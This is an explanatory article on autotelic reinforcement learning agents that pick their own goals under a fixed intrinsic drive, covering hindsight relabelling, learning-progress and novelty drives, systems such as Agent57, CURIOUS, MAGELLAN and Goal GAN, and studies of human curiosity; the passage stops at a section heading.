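# Autotelic agents that invent their own goals under a fixed intrinsic drive

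## What an autotelic agent is

An autotelic agent is a learning system that selects its own goals and generates its own signal of success. In most systems that learn by trial and error, a person supplies both. For example, an engineer decides that a robot should stack blocks and writes the formula that scores the stacking. An autotelic agent starts without a task. It picks a goal, attempts it, judges the result and picks again, building up skills over many rounds. Designers usually still fix a drive, a standing rule that decides which goals are worth taking up, such as a preference for goals on which the agent is improving. The agent's invented goals are the ones it produces under this rule that no person gave it as tasks.

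Research on these agents combines the older fields of developmental robotics, which builds robots to model how children learn, and reinforcement learning, which supplies most of the algorithms. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues set out a common vocabulary for the combined field and used it to classify 27 existing systems.

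### Learning from reward, and from failure

An agent controls a robot arm on a kitchen counter, with a mug in front of it. At each moment, the agent observes a state (where the gripper and mug are) and takes an action (a small movement), and the physics of the kitchen produce a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each such transition. The policy is the function that maps the current state to the next action, and it is the part that training changes. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to a cut-off, after which the scene resets.

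Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. A reward a thousand steps away keeps about nine tenths of its value when γ is 0.9999, but almost none when γ is 0.99. In the ordinary setting, the reward function is part of the problem, and the agent receives only the reward values for the transitions it goes through.

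A robot arm trained with one reward function for putting a mug on a coaster learns only that task. To teach it to put the mug on a shelf, an engineer has to write another reward function and train it again. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the goal as a second input, so the same network produces different movements for "coaster" and "shelf". Learning to push a mug to one spot then helps it push mugs to nearby spots.

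There is a practical obstacle. If the arm earns a reward only when the mug lands on the coaster, a beginner's clumsy pushes almost never earn any, and an unbroken run of failures contains very little to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way round this. Suppose the arm aims for the coaster and the mug ends up beside the sink. As an attempt at the coaster this is a failure, but the same recording is a perfectly good demonstration of how to put a mug beside the sink. So the algorithm stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal swapped for the outcome that the arm actually reached, and it works out the reward afresh for the swapped goal. The swap is legitimate because, as Andrychowicz and colleagues point out, the goal influences the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment. That push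 would have sent the mug to the sink whatever the arm was aiming for. (The learning algorithm does have to be "off-policy", which means able to learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen.)

In a toy problem, the agent had to turn a row of bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. A standard deep-learning algorithm could solve this for rows of up to 13 bits, and for rows of 50 when hindsight relabelling was added. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up a box and place it. The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and learned none of them without it, although half the training episodes for the picking task began with the box already in the gripper. The arm also learned faster when it practised many goals, even when the experimenters cared about only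 one.

According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), hindsight relabelling remains the most common method of its kind, and it assumes that each goal is either reached or not reached and that some function maps every state to the one goal it achieves. These assumptions suit a goal like "mug at this position" but not one like "kitchen looks tidy", because tidiness is a matter of degree and a tidy kitchen also satisfies many other descriptions.

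None of this makes an agent autotelic, because relabelling helps an agent learn to reach goals wherever they come from. In the robot experiments, the target positions came from a random draw that the experimenters had set up.

### Goals as pairs, and the loop that uses them

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R). z is a compact description of the goal, which they call an embedding, such as the coordinates of the coaster or a string of numbers that encodes a picture or a sentence. R is the goal-achievement function, which takes a situation and returns whether, or to what degree, the agent has achieved the goal.

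Both parts are necessary, because the coordinates of the coaster do not determine whether a mug two centimetres off counts as being on it. For goals given as coordinates, a common choice of R returns 1 when the mug is within some threshold distance of the target and 0 otherwise. Another returns the negative of the distance, so the reward always increases as the mug gets closer. For a goal in words, such as "a mug is on the shelf", R can be a classifier that predicts whether the sentence is true of the scene.

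This definition is permissive, because any behaviour that some reward function can define counts as pursuing a goal. Colas and colleagues start from a definition in psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of something in the future that an organism commits itself to approaching or avoiding. In the formal version, z stands in for the representation, and training the policy to maximise R stands in for the commitment. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* that work in this area tends to rely on the "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising a cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. A goal is then a parameter that indicates which reward function the agent is maximising, and a skill is the policy that goes with it.

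Colas and colleagues give a short learning loop for autotelic agents. In the kitchen, it works as follows.

1. The agent observes the starting state: mug at the left end of the counter.
2. The goal sampler, the part that picks the next goal, draws a description z. This time it is "mug on the coaster".
3. The goal-conditioned policy acts on that description until the episode ends. The mug comes to rest beside the sink.
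4. The agent stores every transition in memory as a bare record of state, action and next state, with no reward attached.
5. It draws a batch of old transitions from memory and relabels them in hindsight, so that some of the coaster attempt now serves as practice for "mug beside the sink".
6. It computes an internal reward for each relabelled transition with its own goal-achievement function.
7. It updates the policy on those rewards. In the full version of the loop it also updates its goal descriptions, its goal-achievement function and its goal sampler, and then the next episode begins.

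An autotelic agent receives no reward from outside. Its formal problem has states, actions, dynamics and starting conditions, but no reward function, so there is no obvious score for grading the result. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as how much of the environment the agent has covered, how often it succeeds at goals the experimenter held back, or how quickly it learns a later task.

### What the agent learns and what it is given

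Four parts of this machinery can come either from the designer or from learning:

- how the agent describes goals (the embedding z);
- which goals exist for it (the goal space);
- which goal to pick next (the goal sampler);
- how to judge success (the goal-achievement function).

Colas and colleagues call any architecture autotelic if the agent selects its own goals, and they consider it more advanced the more of the other parts it learns. A simple robot arm in a kitchen would qualify even if its designer supplied the coordinate system, the edges of the counter and the distance rule, and the agent only picked the spots. It would invent goals roughly as a person invents a number when asked for one between 1 and 100, by choosing from a range someone else set.

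Much of the literature is near this end. In 12 of the 27 systems in the table by Colas and colleagues, the designers supply both the goal descriptions and the test of success. Another nine, including Goal GAN and RIG, learn something about how to represent goals but use a predefined test. RIG, for example, learns to compress camera images into short codes, samples target codes, and measures success as the distance between codes. The remaining six, including IMAGINE, also learn the test.

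An instruction-following agent can have the same policy network as an autotelic one. An arm that obeys a thousand different spoken commands is goal-conditioned but not autotelic, because the commands come from someone else. The distinction doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) compares the instruction-following agent to a child under a tutor's step-by-step direction, and the autotelic agent to a child in free play.

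Agents that seek only novelty or surprise also fall outside the definition, because they have no goals to select. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* sorts computational models of intrinsic motivation, which is motivation by something in the activity or the learning itself, into three classes. In knowledge-based models, motivation depends on how the agent's predictions compare with what it then senses. In competence-based models, it depends on how close the agent gets to a goal it set itself. In morphological models, it depends only on how the agent's current sensor and motor signals relate to one another, regardless of what it has learned before. A robot arm in a kitchen that is rewarded for surprise might spend its days opening the tap because it can't predict the spray, but it never holds a description of an outcome and checks whether the world matches it. An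 autotelic agent can still use novelty to choose between goals. Several autotelic systems in the survey do this by picking goals from rarely visited parts of the goal space.

### Where the agent ends

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) contrasts classical reinforcement learning, where the reward function is part of the environment, with autotelic agents, which contain their own reward function and goal sampler. This distinction depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. If a small program issues random commands to the obedient kitchen arm, the combined system is autotelic when we count the program as part of the agent, but the arm is just following instructions when we count the program as part of its surroundings.

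Colas and colleagues apply this move to a well-known system. Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built at DeepMind, was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a collection of Atari video games. It trains a family of 32 policies inside one network. Each policy has its own pair of settings: a weight β, which fixes how much a bonus for novelty counts next to the points scored in the game, and a discount factor γ between 0.99 and 0.9999. The reward for a given policy is

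reward = game points + β × novelty bonus.

At the start of each episode, a meta-controller picks one of the 32 pairs, and the agent uses it for the whole episode. The meta-controller learns from the episode's game score and more often picks pairs that have recently scored well, while still trying others. Badia and colleagues present this as a way to balance exploring a game against exploiting what the agent already knows about it.

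Colas and colleagues redescribe Agent57's pair of settings as a goal embedding, its mixed reward as the goal-achievement function, and its meta-controller as a goal sampler. Under this description, if the meta-controller counts as part of the agent, Agent57 is autotelic without any change to its code.

The redescription follows from the definitions, but it fits them awkwardly in two ways. First, a pair such as "weigh novelty heavily and look only a short way ahead" describes no condition of the game for the agent to bring about. It seems more like a temperament than a goal, and it qualifies only because the definition counts any parameter of a reward function. Second, Colas and colleagues call the redescribed agent intrinsically motivated, but its sampler is trained on the game score, which is an ordinary external reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan had already warned against confusing "internal"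 with "intrinsic". A child who does homework because it may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but the homework is still a means to something else. Similarly, moving the meta-controller inside the agent's boundary makes Agent57's choice of settings internal, but that choice is still a means to a higher score.

So the label "autotelic" is less informative than it seems. It is more useful to know which of the four parts the system learns and what signal trains its goal sampler, since those facts don't depend on how anyone defines the term.

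### From flow to a drive with goals beneath it

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied chess players, rock climbers, dancers and surgeons for a book published in 1975, and used "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", to describe activities that people want to do for their own sake. His team later came to say "flow" instead, as University of Chicago Magazine's *What's in a game?* recounts. He held that flow arises when the challenge of an activity matches a person's skill. Steels applied this idea to machines in *The Architecture of Flow*, arguing that an autotelic agent must be able to sense its own skill and the difficulty of a task, adjust that difficulty, and weigh the match between the two when choosing what to do. Developmental roboticists were meanwhile building robots that explored by setting themselves goals, and Colas and colleagues applied the word to that work.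 As a technical term, "autotelic" now describes an agent that produces its own goals, whether or not it pursues any of them for their own sake.

The learning loop changes the policy from one round to the next, and in the more ambitious designs it also changes the goal descriptions, the test of success and the sampler's preferences. No step in the loop changes the rule for updating those preferences. That rule is the drive, so these agents have two levels, with a fixed drive above a changing set of goals. If the kitchen arm's drive favours goals on which it is improving, for example, the sampler may choose mug placements for weeks. Once the arm places mugs reliably, it stops improving at them, and the sampler turns to the drawer, still following the drive its designer wrote. Agent57 has the same two levels, with the game score above and the 32 pairs of settings below.

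Colas and colleagues compare such an agent to a curious scientist who could "decide of its own agenda" with only curiosity as a guide, though somebody else chose the agent's curiosity. If the arm stops practicing with mugs as soon as they stop yielding improvement, improvement may have been its aim all along and the mugs only a means. But the policy that moves the arm trains only on whether the mug reached its place, not on the drive's signal. Whether the invented goals belong to the agent or only serve the drive it was given depends on whether one takes its motivation to be the drive that selects the goals or the goals that train the policy.

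## The fixed drive and how it ranks goals

Before each attempt, the goal sampler chooses among the goals the agent can represent, using scores from the drive. Designers have tried several drives, which can lead the same agent to pursue very different goals. Most depend on the agent's competence C(g), its probability of reaching goal g with its current policy. The agent can't observe this probability directly, so it estimates C(g) from past attempts. If the kitchen arm opened the drawer in 8 of its last 20 tries, its estimate is 0.4.

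### The main drives

Novelty favours outcomes that the agent has rarely produced. If n(g) is the number of times the agent has reached goal g, a simple version is

novelty(g) = 1 / (1 + n(g)).

Counting works for a short list of goals. But positions and pictures never repeat exactly, so the novelty-seeking systems in the survey by Colas and colleagues train a model to estimate how crowded each region of the goal space is.

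Intermediate difficulty favours goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always. One way to write it is

difficulty score(g) = C(g) × (1 − C(g)).

One way to score a goal is to multiply the agent's success rate on it by its failure rate. The score is 0 for goals that always fail or always succeed, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. (Goal GAN instead keeps goals whose success rate falls between two thresholds.) The hope is that the agent learns most by practicing goals at the edge of its ability.

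Competence alone can also serve as the drive. An agent that ranks goals by C(g) repeats what it already does well, and one that ranks them by 1 − C(g) always attempts what it does worst.

Learning progress is the change in competence over a stretch of practice:

progress(g) = C_now(g) − C_before(g).

Researchers have used learning progress since the 1990s, at first to reward agents for getting better at prediction. Oudeyer and Kaplan suggested in 2007 that it could reward agents for getting better at goals. Many systems now use its absolute value:

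absolute progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|.

The absolute value matters when an agent gets worse at a goal. A neural network can lose an old skill while it trains on a new one, because both depend on the same weights. Progress on the old skill is then negative, so a sampler that uses signed progress avoids that goal just when the agent needs to practice it. With the absolute value, a drop of 0.3 counts as much as a gain of 0.3, so the sampler returns to the goal.

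Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the absolute version also describes people better. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% in a stable task to 40% three or four trials after the task changed, then slowly fell back. They also point out that learning progress has no standard formula. Researchers have computed it from prediction errors, the percentage of correct answers, competence and the precision of an agent's internal model.

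### Why past progress stands in for future progress

A designer would like to know how much the agent would gain by practising a goal next. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) define this gain as the agent's competence after k more episodes on the goal, minus its competence now. The agent could measure this only by practising every candidate goal before choosing one, which would defeat the purpose of choosing. So they follow most earlier work and use the gain over the last k episodes instead.

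Ranking goals by recent improvement works when the rate of learning changes slowly, because a goal that improved last week will probably improve this week too. It fails at both ends of the learning curve. An arm that has just mastered opening a drawer still shows a large recent gain, so it keeps opening the drawer for a while even though it has little left to learn. A goal that the arm has never reached shows no gain, even if the next attempt would succeed.

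### Four goals in the kitchen

Suppose the kitchen arm can choose among four goals and has measured its competence on each one twice. The numbers here are invented.

| Goal | Times reached | Competence before | Competence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster (mastered) | 300 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mug on a shelf beyond its reach (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tossed bottle cap lands face up (chance) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
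| Drawer open (improving) | 30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The formulas then give these scores:

| Drive | Mug | Shelf | Bottle cap | Drawer | Top goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.003 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Shelf |
| Intermediate difficulty | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Bottle cap |
| High competence | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Mug |
| Low competence | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Shelf |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Drawer |
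| Absolute progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Drawer |

Ranking goals by novelty or by low competence keeps sending the arm to the shelf, because failing there never lowers the shelf's score. A designer can prevent this by restricting the sampler to outcomes the arm has already produced. Ranking by novelty would then select the drawer, but the arm would never aim at anything it hadn't already done by accident.

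Under intermediate difficulty, the bottle cap scores slightly higher than the drawer. The problem gets worse as the arm masters the drawer, because the drawer's score falls towards 0 while the cap's stays at 0.25 however long the arm practises. Colas and colleagues note more generally that a middling success rate can mean either that the agent hasn't yet learned something or that the environment makes the outcome partly random. Learning progress distinguishes the two cases, at least when the measurements are exact.

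In practice the sampler doesn't always take the top goal. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, use a rule that mixes progress with random choice:

probability of picking g = ε/N + (1 − ε) × absolute progress(g) / (sum of absolute progress over all N options).

Here ε is the share of random exploration. With ε = 0.2 and the four goals above, the arm attempts the drawer 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. These occasional attempts would let the arm find out if someone had lowered the shelf.

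Suppose the arm practises the drawer for so long that its competence with the mug drops from 0.95 to 0.65, while recent progress on the drawer is still 0.20. The mug's absolute progress is 0.30, so the arm attempts the mug 53% of the time and the drawer 37% of the time. With plain progress, the mug would get only its 5% random share. One variant in the survey multiplies absolute progress by the failure rate, so that the agent prefers goals it is still bad at. If the arm still succeeds on 40% of its drawer attempts, the drawer scores 0.12 and the mug 0.105, so the drawer ranks first again.

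### How chance can look like progress

The bottle cap scored 0 for progress only because the table used exact probabilities. A real agent has to estimate them by counting successes. If the arm tosses the cap 10 times and later tosses it 10 more, it might succeed 4 times and then 6, which looks the same as the drawer's improvement of 0.2. A gap at least this large appears in about half of all such pairs of measurements.

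Attempts at the impossible shelf always fail, so the sampler has no random variation to mistake for progress. This variation is largest for goals with success rates near 50%, so an agent that estimates progress from few attempts tends to favor those goals even when it isn't improving at them, as does an agent that seeks intermediate difficulty.

Taking the absolute value adds to the problem, because the cap's false gains and false losses then both count instead of averaging out to zero. With 10 attempts per measurement, the cap's average score is about 0.18, almost as high as the drawer's true 0.20. With 100 attempts, the average drops to about 0.06, and a gap of 0.2 appears less than 1% of the time. But 100 attempts take ten times as long to collect, so the agent is slower to notice real changes.

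### From a few kinds of goals to thousands

CURIOUS, the system that used the sampling rule above, controlled a simulated robot arm facing two cubes. Its designers defined four kinds of goals: reaching a point, pushing a cube to a spot, picking a cube up and placing it, and stacking one cube on the other. The agent tested itself in about one episode in ten. For each kind of goal, it computed progress as its success rate over the latest tests minus its success rate over an equal number of earlier ones. It used this measure to choose which kind of goal to attempt and which kind to learn about from stored experience.

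The arm worked through the four kinds of goals roughly in order of difficulty, though nobody had programmed that order. In another experiment, Colas, Fournier and colleagues shifted the perceived position of one cube partway through training. Agents that followed absolute progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose kinds of goals at random needed 78,000. The advantage over random choice also grew as the experimenters added up to seven impossible kinds of goals. The experimenters acknowledged that their estimate of progress lagged behind the agent's actual progress, so the agent sometimes kept practising things it had already mastered.

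Averaging over tests is practical for eleven kinds of goals, but not when the goals are thousands of different sentences. An agent with 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes can attempt each goal only 20 times on average. Testing the agent separately, at 2,048 tests per goal, would take more than 51 million episodes for a single round. An expert could sort the goals into groups and average within each group, as CURIOUS did with its kinds of goals, but this hides differences within a group and ignores how practice in one group can improve competence in another.

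### How MAGELLAN predicts competence

Gaven and colleagues train their agent to predict its own competence, so experience with one goal also informs its estimates for similar goals. The agent is built on Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One copy of the model serves as the policy and learns to act, and another serves as the competence predictor.

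1. The predictor receives a text that states the goal and describes the scene, including the objects in view and what the agent is carrying.
2. The language model turns this text into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the goal in that scene.
3. A small neural network on top converts the representation into an estimated probability of success.
4. Training compares these estimates with what happened in the 5,000 most recent episodes, giving more weight to the newest, and adjusts both the small network and the representation beneath it.
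5. After every update, the system saves a copy of the predictor. It keeps the last 100 copies.

To score a goal, MAGELLAN asks the newest and the oldest saved predictor for their estimates and takes the difference:

absolute progress(g) = |C_newest(g) − C_oldest(g)|.

If the agent has recently learned to grow carrots, the newest predictor will probably give a higher estimate for growing cucumbers too, because the model represents the two goals similarly. The cucumber goal then shows progress even if the agent has never attempted it. The method needs no extra test episodes because it learns from the agent's ordinary attempts.

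Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text world they built for the purpose. The agent can grasp an object, grow a plant by bringing water to a seed, grow a herbivore by feeding it a grown plant, and grow a carnivore by feeding it a grown herbivore. Growing a lion from scratch takes at least 10 actions, and the agent has at most 15. A goal combines an instruction with the objects present, so "grow a lion" can be possible in one scene but impossible in another that has no water.

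The main experiment used about 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% herbivores and 0.1% carnivores (about 30 goals). In the full set of nearly 20 million combinations, 92% are impossible. Gaven and colleagues reduced that share because random exploration would otherwise have taken too long to find any goal on which the agent could improve. So progress can guide an agent only after it has reached such a goal by some other means.

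### What the tests of MAGELLAN found

They compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals, training each for 500,000 episodes and repeating every run with eight random seeds:

- uniform choice, which picks goals at random;
- separate records, which compute progress for each goal only from the agent's own attempts at that goal;
- expert groups, which average those records over five groups of goals that the experimenters defined, with all the impossible goals in one group.

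All the methods did about equally well at grasping. On the three growing tasks, MAGELLAN beat uniform choice and separate records, and it was the only method without expert groups to reach at least 90% success in every category. With separate records, the agents never mastered growing carnivores. Agents learned faster with expert groups than with MAGELLAN, but the groups gave them a great deal of help, because much of the problem in Little-Zoo is knowing which goals are impossible. Gaven and colleagues note that the expert-group method would have failed completely if its groups had mixed possible and impossible goals.

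The predictor also had to reshape the language model's representation. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants. In the full version, the representation began with no visible order and ended with similar goals close together. It also grouped impossible goals by what was missing from the scene, such as water.

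In another test, they measured how far each method's estimate of competence was from the agent's real success rate on goals that it had never seen in training. These are the average errors, where 0 is a perfect prediction:

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
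| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method that keeps separate records got a perfect score on carnivores by accident. It assigns a competence of 0 to any goal without a record, which happened to be right because its agents never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN's error of 0.30 reflects a real weakness, because MAGELLAN overestimated how well the agent's skill with familiar carnivores would carry over to new ones.

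Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals with new ones at several points in training. When the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN identified similar goals in the new set, so the agent kept practising them and did about as well as with expert groups. But when the agent had mastered grasping and plants and had not yet begun to improve on anything else, absolute progress was 0 for every goal, so the drive could not rank them and the agent had to search at random. A random draw from the whole set lands on a herbivore goal about once in 150 attempts. An agent with expert groups draws a group first, so it lands on a herbivore goal about once in five attempts, and it was quicker to find new goals to learn.

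These results come from a small model in a controlled world, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to open-ended learning in the real world. Little-Zoo tests whether an agent can avoid impossible goals, but it is deterministic, so it has no equivalent of the bottle cap.

### Whether people choose goals by progress

A study of human learners did include one. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose freely among four guessing games over 250 rounds. In each game, the player guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. Three games followed rules of increasing complexity, and in the fourth the answers were random. The researchers told about half the participants to learn as much as possible and to expect a test, and told the others to play whatever they liked.

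To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each game a value:

value = w₁ × recent success rate + w₂ × recent progress.

They computed both quantities from a player's last 15 rounds of a game and estimated the weights w₁ and w₂ separately for each person. The formula with both terms fitted better than a formula with only one for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others. So recent progress helps predict what people choose, whether or not anyone has asked them to learn.

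The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups, with a wide spread, so many people must have leaned away from games in which they were improving. Among the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out games with a low success rate. The latter tended to get stuck on the random game, as the low-competence drive gets stuck on the shelf. This comparison can't show that following progress caused the better learning, because people who learn a hard rule quickly also have more progress to follow.

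People who were told to learn did learn more on average than those who played as they liked, but they also spent more of their time on the random game (37% compared with 23%).

Other experiments support the same general idea. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), also by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding and tended to switch to characters that were newer to them and offered more progress. Novelty also mattered in both studies, so neither is evidence for a single drive. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reviews some rival accounts of curiosity. On one account, people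 become curious when they notice a gap in what they know, and on another, when they expect that looking further will teach them something.

That expectation may matter most before any improvement shows. Someone trying the combinations of a lock one by one fails every time until the last, so their measured progress is zero throughout, yet each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress, meaning progress that a learner can infer before performance changes. They measured how much of the search remained:

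search remaining = 1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences).

Remaining search becomes 0 once the person finds the answer. In the experiment, 175 students chose which of six potions to make and then looked for the right ingredients. Some potions had 12 possible ingredient sequences and others had 24. A student who had tried 6 of 12 sequences without success would have a remaining search of 0.5, while ordinary learning progress would still be 0.

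Molinaro and colleagues compared several models of the students' choices. A model that combined performance with latent progress was the best fit for an estimated 63% of the students, compared with 12% for the model that combined performance with ordinary learning progress. Most students concentrated on potions they couldn't yet make but were close to solving, though a group of eight mostly repeated a few potions they could already make.

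The game favoured latent progress by design. Each potion had a short list of possible recipes and wrong answers stayed wrong, so counting failures was informative. Successes were too rare at first for watching for improvement to be informative. A robot learning to open a drawer has no such list of movements to cross off. Molinaro and colleagues suggest adding latent progress to autotelic agents, but say this would need a more general definition. Such a definition would address the main weakness of past progress, which gives no signal before the first success.

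### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared people with artificial agents directly. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to aim for. They also trained artificial agents in the game for a million steps each. Their study didn't test learning progress. It looked at three other quantities that designers use as drives:

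- entropy, which measures how varied the visited situations are: −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in situation s;
- information gain, which measures how new the observed results of actions are, with less credit for each repetition;
- empowerment, which measures how much the player's choice of action determines what happens next.

In this first version of the study, the people who explored the game most successfully also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not reliably higher information gain. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared that November, reported that all three correlated positively with success in both children and adults. In children, success still correlated more strongly with entropy and empowerment than with information gain.

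Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest from this that seeking new situations is more useful early on and seeking control more useful later. This may be good advice for designers, but it is weak evidence that people change their motives as they play, because agents trained on a single fixed reward showed the same pattern. The pattern could arise because new situations run out sooner than ways to control them.

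Lidayan and colleagues report that adults also explored better than the agents trained to seek novelty or varied situations, and that the agents needed over 100 times as much experience to reach similar results. Some of this gap probably comes from what people already know, since most participants had played video games before. An agent rewarded for the game's own achievements also outperformed the novelty-seeking agents on most measures, but the comparison favours it because most measures counted those same achievements.

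The children also talked to themselves as they played. Among the 10 who spoke enough to analyse, those whose remarks were more often about goals, such as needing wood, unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Lidayan and colleagues consider this finding preliminary.

### What the designer still fixes

MAGELLAN learns how to act, how competent it is and which goals resemble each other. But Gaven and colleagues set three things that determine which goals the agent pursues, and training doesn't change them.

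- The measure is the absolute change in the agent's probability of success, where a test built into Little-Zoo decides what counts as success.
- The time window runs from the oldest of the 100 saved predictors to the newest, with one saved for every 32 updates of the policy.
- The share of random exploration starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

Because the measure counts only changes in success, improving at a pointless goal scores as well as improving at a useful one, which is one reason some later systems have a language model judge which goals are interesting. A longer window would smooth out noise but keep the agent longer on goals it has already mastered. With random exploration at 20% in a world where 80% of goals are impossible, at least 16% of the agent's attempts go to impossible goals, however well it has learned to recognise them.

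## How Goal GAN samples goals and IMAGINE composes new ones

A drive can rank only the goals that an agent is able to represent, so it matters where those goals come from. Researchers describe many systems as inventing goals, but a "new" goal can mean three different things. In the case of the kitchen arm, it could be:

- an untried point in a space given in advance: the designer decides that a goal is a position on the counter, and the arm picks a spot where it has never put the mug;
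- a point in a learned space: a network learns to compress the arm's camera pictures into short codes, and the arm picks a new code as its target;
- a description of an outcome never met: the arm has put a mug in the sink and a spoon in the drawer, and it sets itself the goal "put the mug in the drawer".

This division follows the survey by Colas and colleagues, which separates goal spaces that engineers define, goal spaces that a network learns from past outcomes, and goals outside anything the agent has experienced. Goal GAN (2018) picks untried points in a space its designers chose, while IMAGINE (2020) composes sentences about outcomes that nobody has described to it.

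### How Goal GAN finds goals of the right difficulty

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) wanted a single policy that could reach any position in its surroundings. In their main experiments, the agent is a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, and a goal is a pair of coordinates (x, y). The ant earns a reward of 1 if its centre of mass comes within 0.5 metres of that point, and 0 otherwise. The episode ends as soon as the ant succeeds, so its average reward on a goal equals its competence C(g).

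Goal GAN favours goals of intermediate difficulty, so after each round of training it labels every goal the ant has just attempted:

y(g) = 1 if 0.1 ≤ success rate ≤ 0.9, and y(g) = 0 otherwise.

The success rate comes from the ant's attempts during training. This avoids separate test runs, but most goals get at most four attempts. With four attempts, the rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a goal gets the label 1 whenever the ant has both succeeded and failed at it. Florensa and colleagues could therefore set the lower threshold anywhere below 0.25 and the upper one anywhere above 0.75 with basically the same result.

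Labels from so few attempts are noisy. If the ant reaches a goal only 5% of the time, four attempts still give a mix of successes and failures in nearly one case in five. The noise seems to do little harm, though. When the experimenters labelled goals from three fresh attempts with the latest policy, the ant learned only slightly faster.

The labels cover goals that the ant has already tried. To produce others, the system uses a generative adversarial network (the GAN in its name), which is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns four random numbers z into a goal G(z). The discriminator D gives any goal a score, and training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

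loss(D) = average over past goals of [ y(g) × (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y(g)) × (D(g) + 1)² ] + average over generated goals of (D(G(z)) + 1)²

In words, the discriminator should give +1 to past goals of the right difficulty, −1 to past goals that were too easy or too hard, and −1 to everything the generator made. The generator has a loss of its own:

loss(G) = average over generated goals of D(G(z))²

This loss is lowest when the discriminator scores the generator's goals at 0, halfway between good and bad. It gives that score when it receives good and generated goals equally often and can't distinguish them.

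If the discriminator gives a score of 0.4 to a past goal that the ant reached in two of four attempts, that goal adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the discriminator's loss. A past goal that the ant never reached adds (0.4 + 1)² = 1.96 at the same score, so training pushes its score down hard. A generated goal with a score of 0.4 also adds 1.96 to the discriminator's loss, but only 0.16 to the generator's. An ordinary GAN of this type has no term for bad past goals. Florensa and colleagues added one because good goals are scarce and the networks can learn from the bad ones which goals to avoid.

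An untrained generator would mostly produce goals that the ant can't reach. The experimenters therefore first train the generator to reproduce the places where the untrained ant happened to go. They also add random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to each coordinate of every generated goal to spread the goals beyond places the ant has already been.

Two thirds of the goals in each round come from the generator and one third from a list of earlier goals, so that the ant keeps practising goals it has already learned to reach. A goal joins the list only if it is farther than the 0.5-metre tolerance from every goal already there, which keeps the list from filling up with near-copies from one small area. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on this mixture, and the cycle starts again with new labels. The difficulty labels train the generator but are not part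 of the ant's reward, which depends only on whether it reached the point.

### What the ant and the mazes showed

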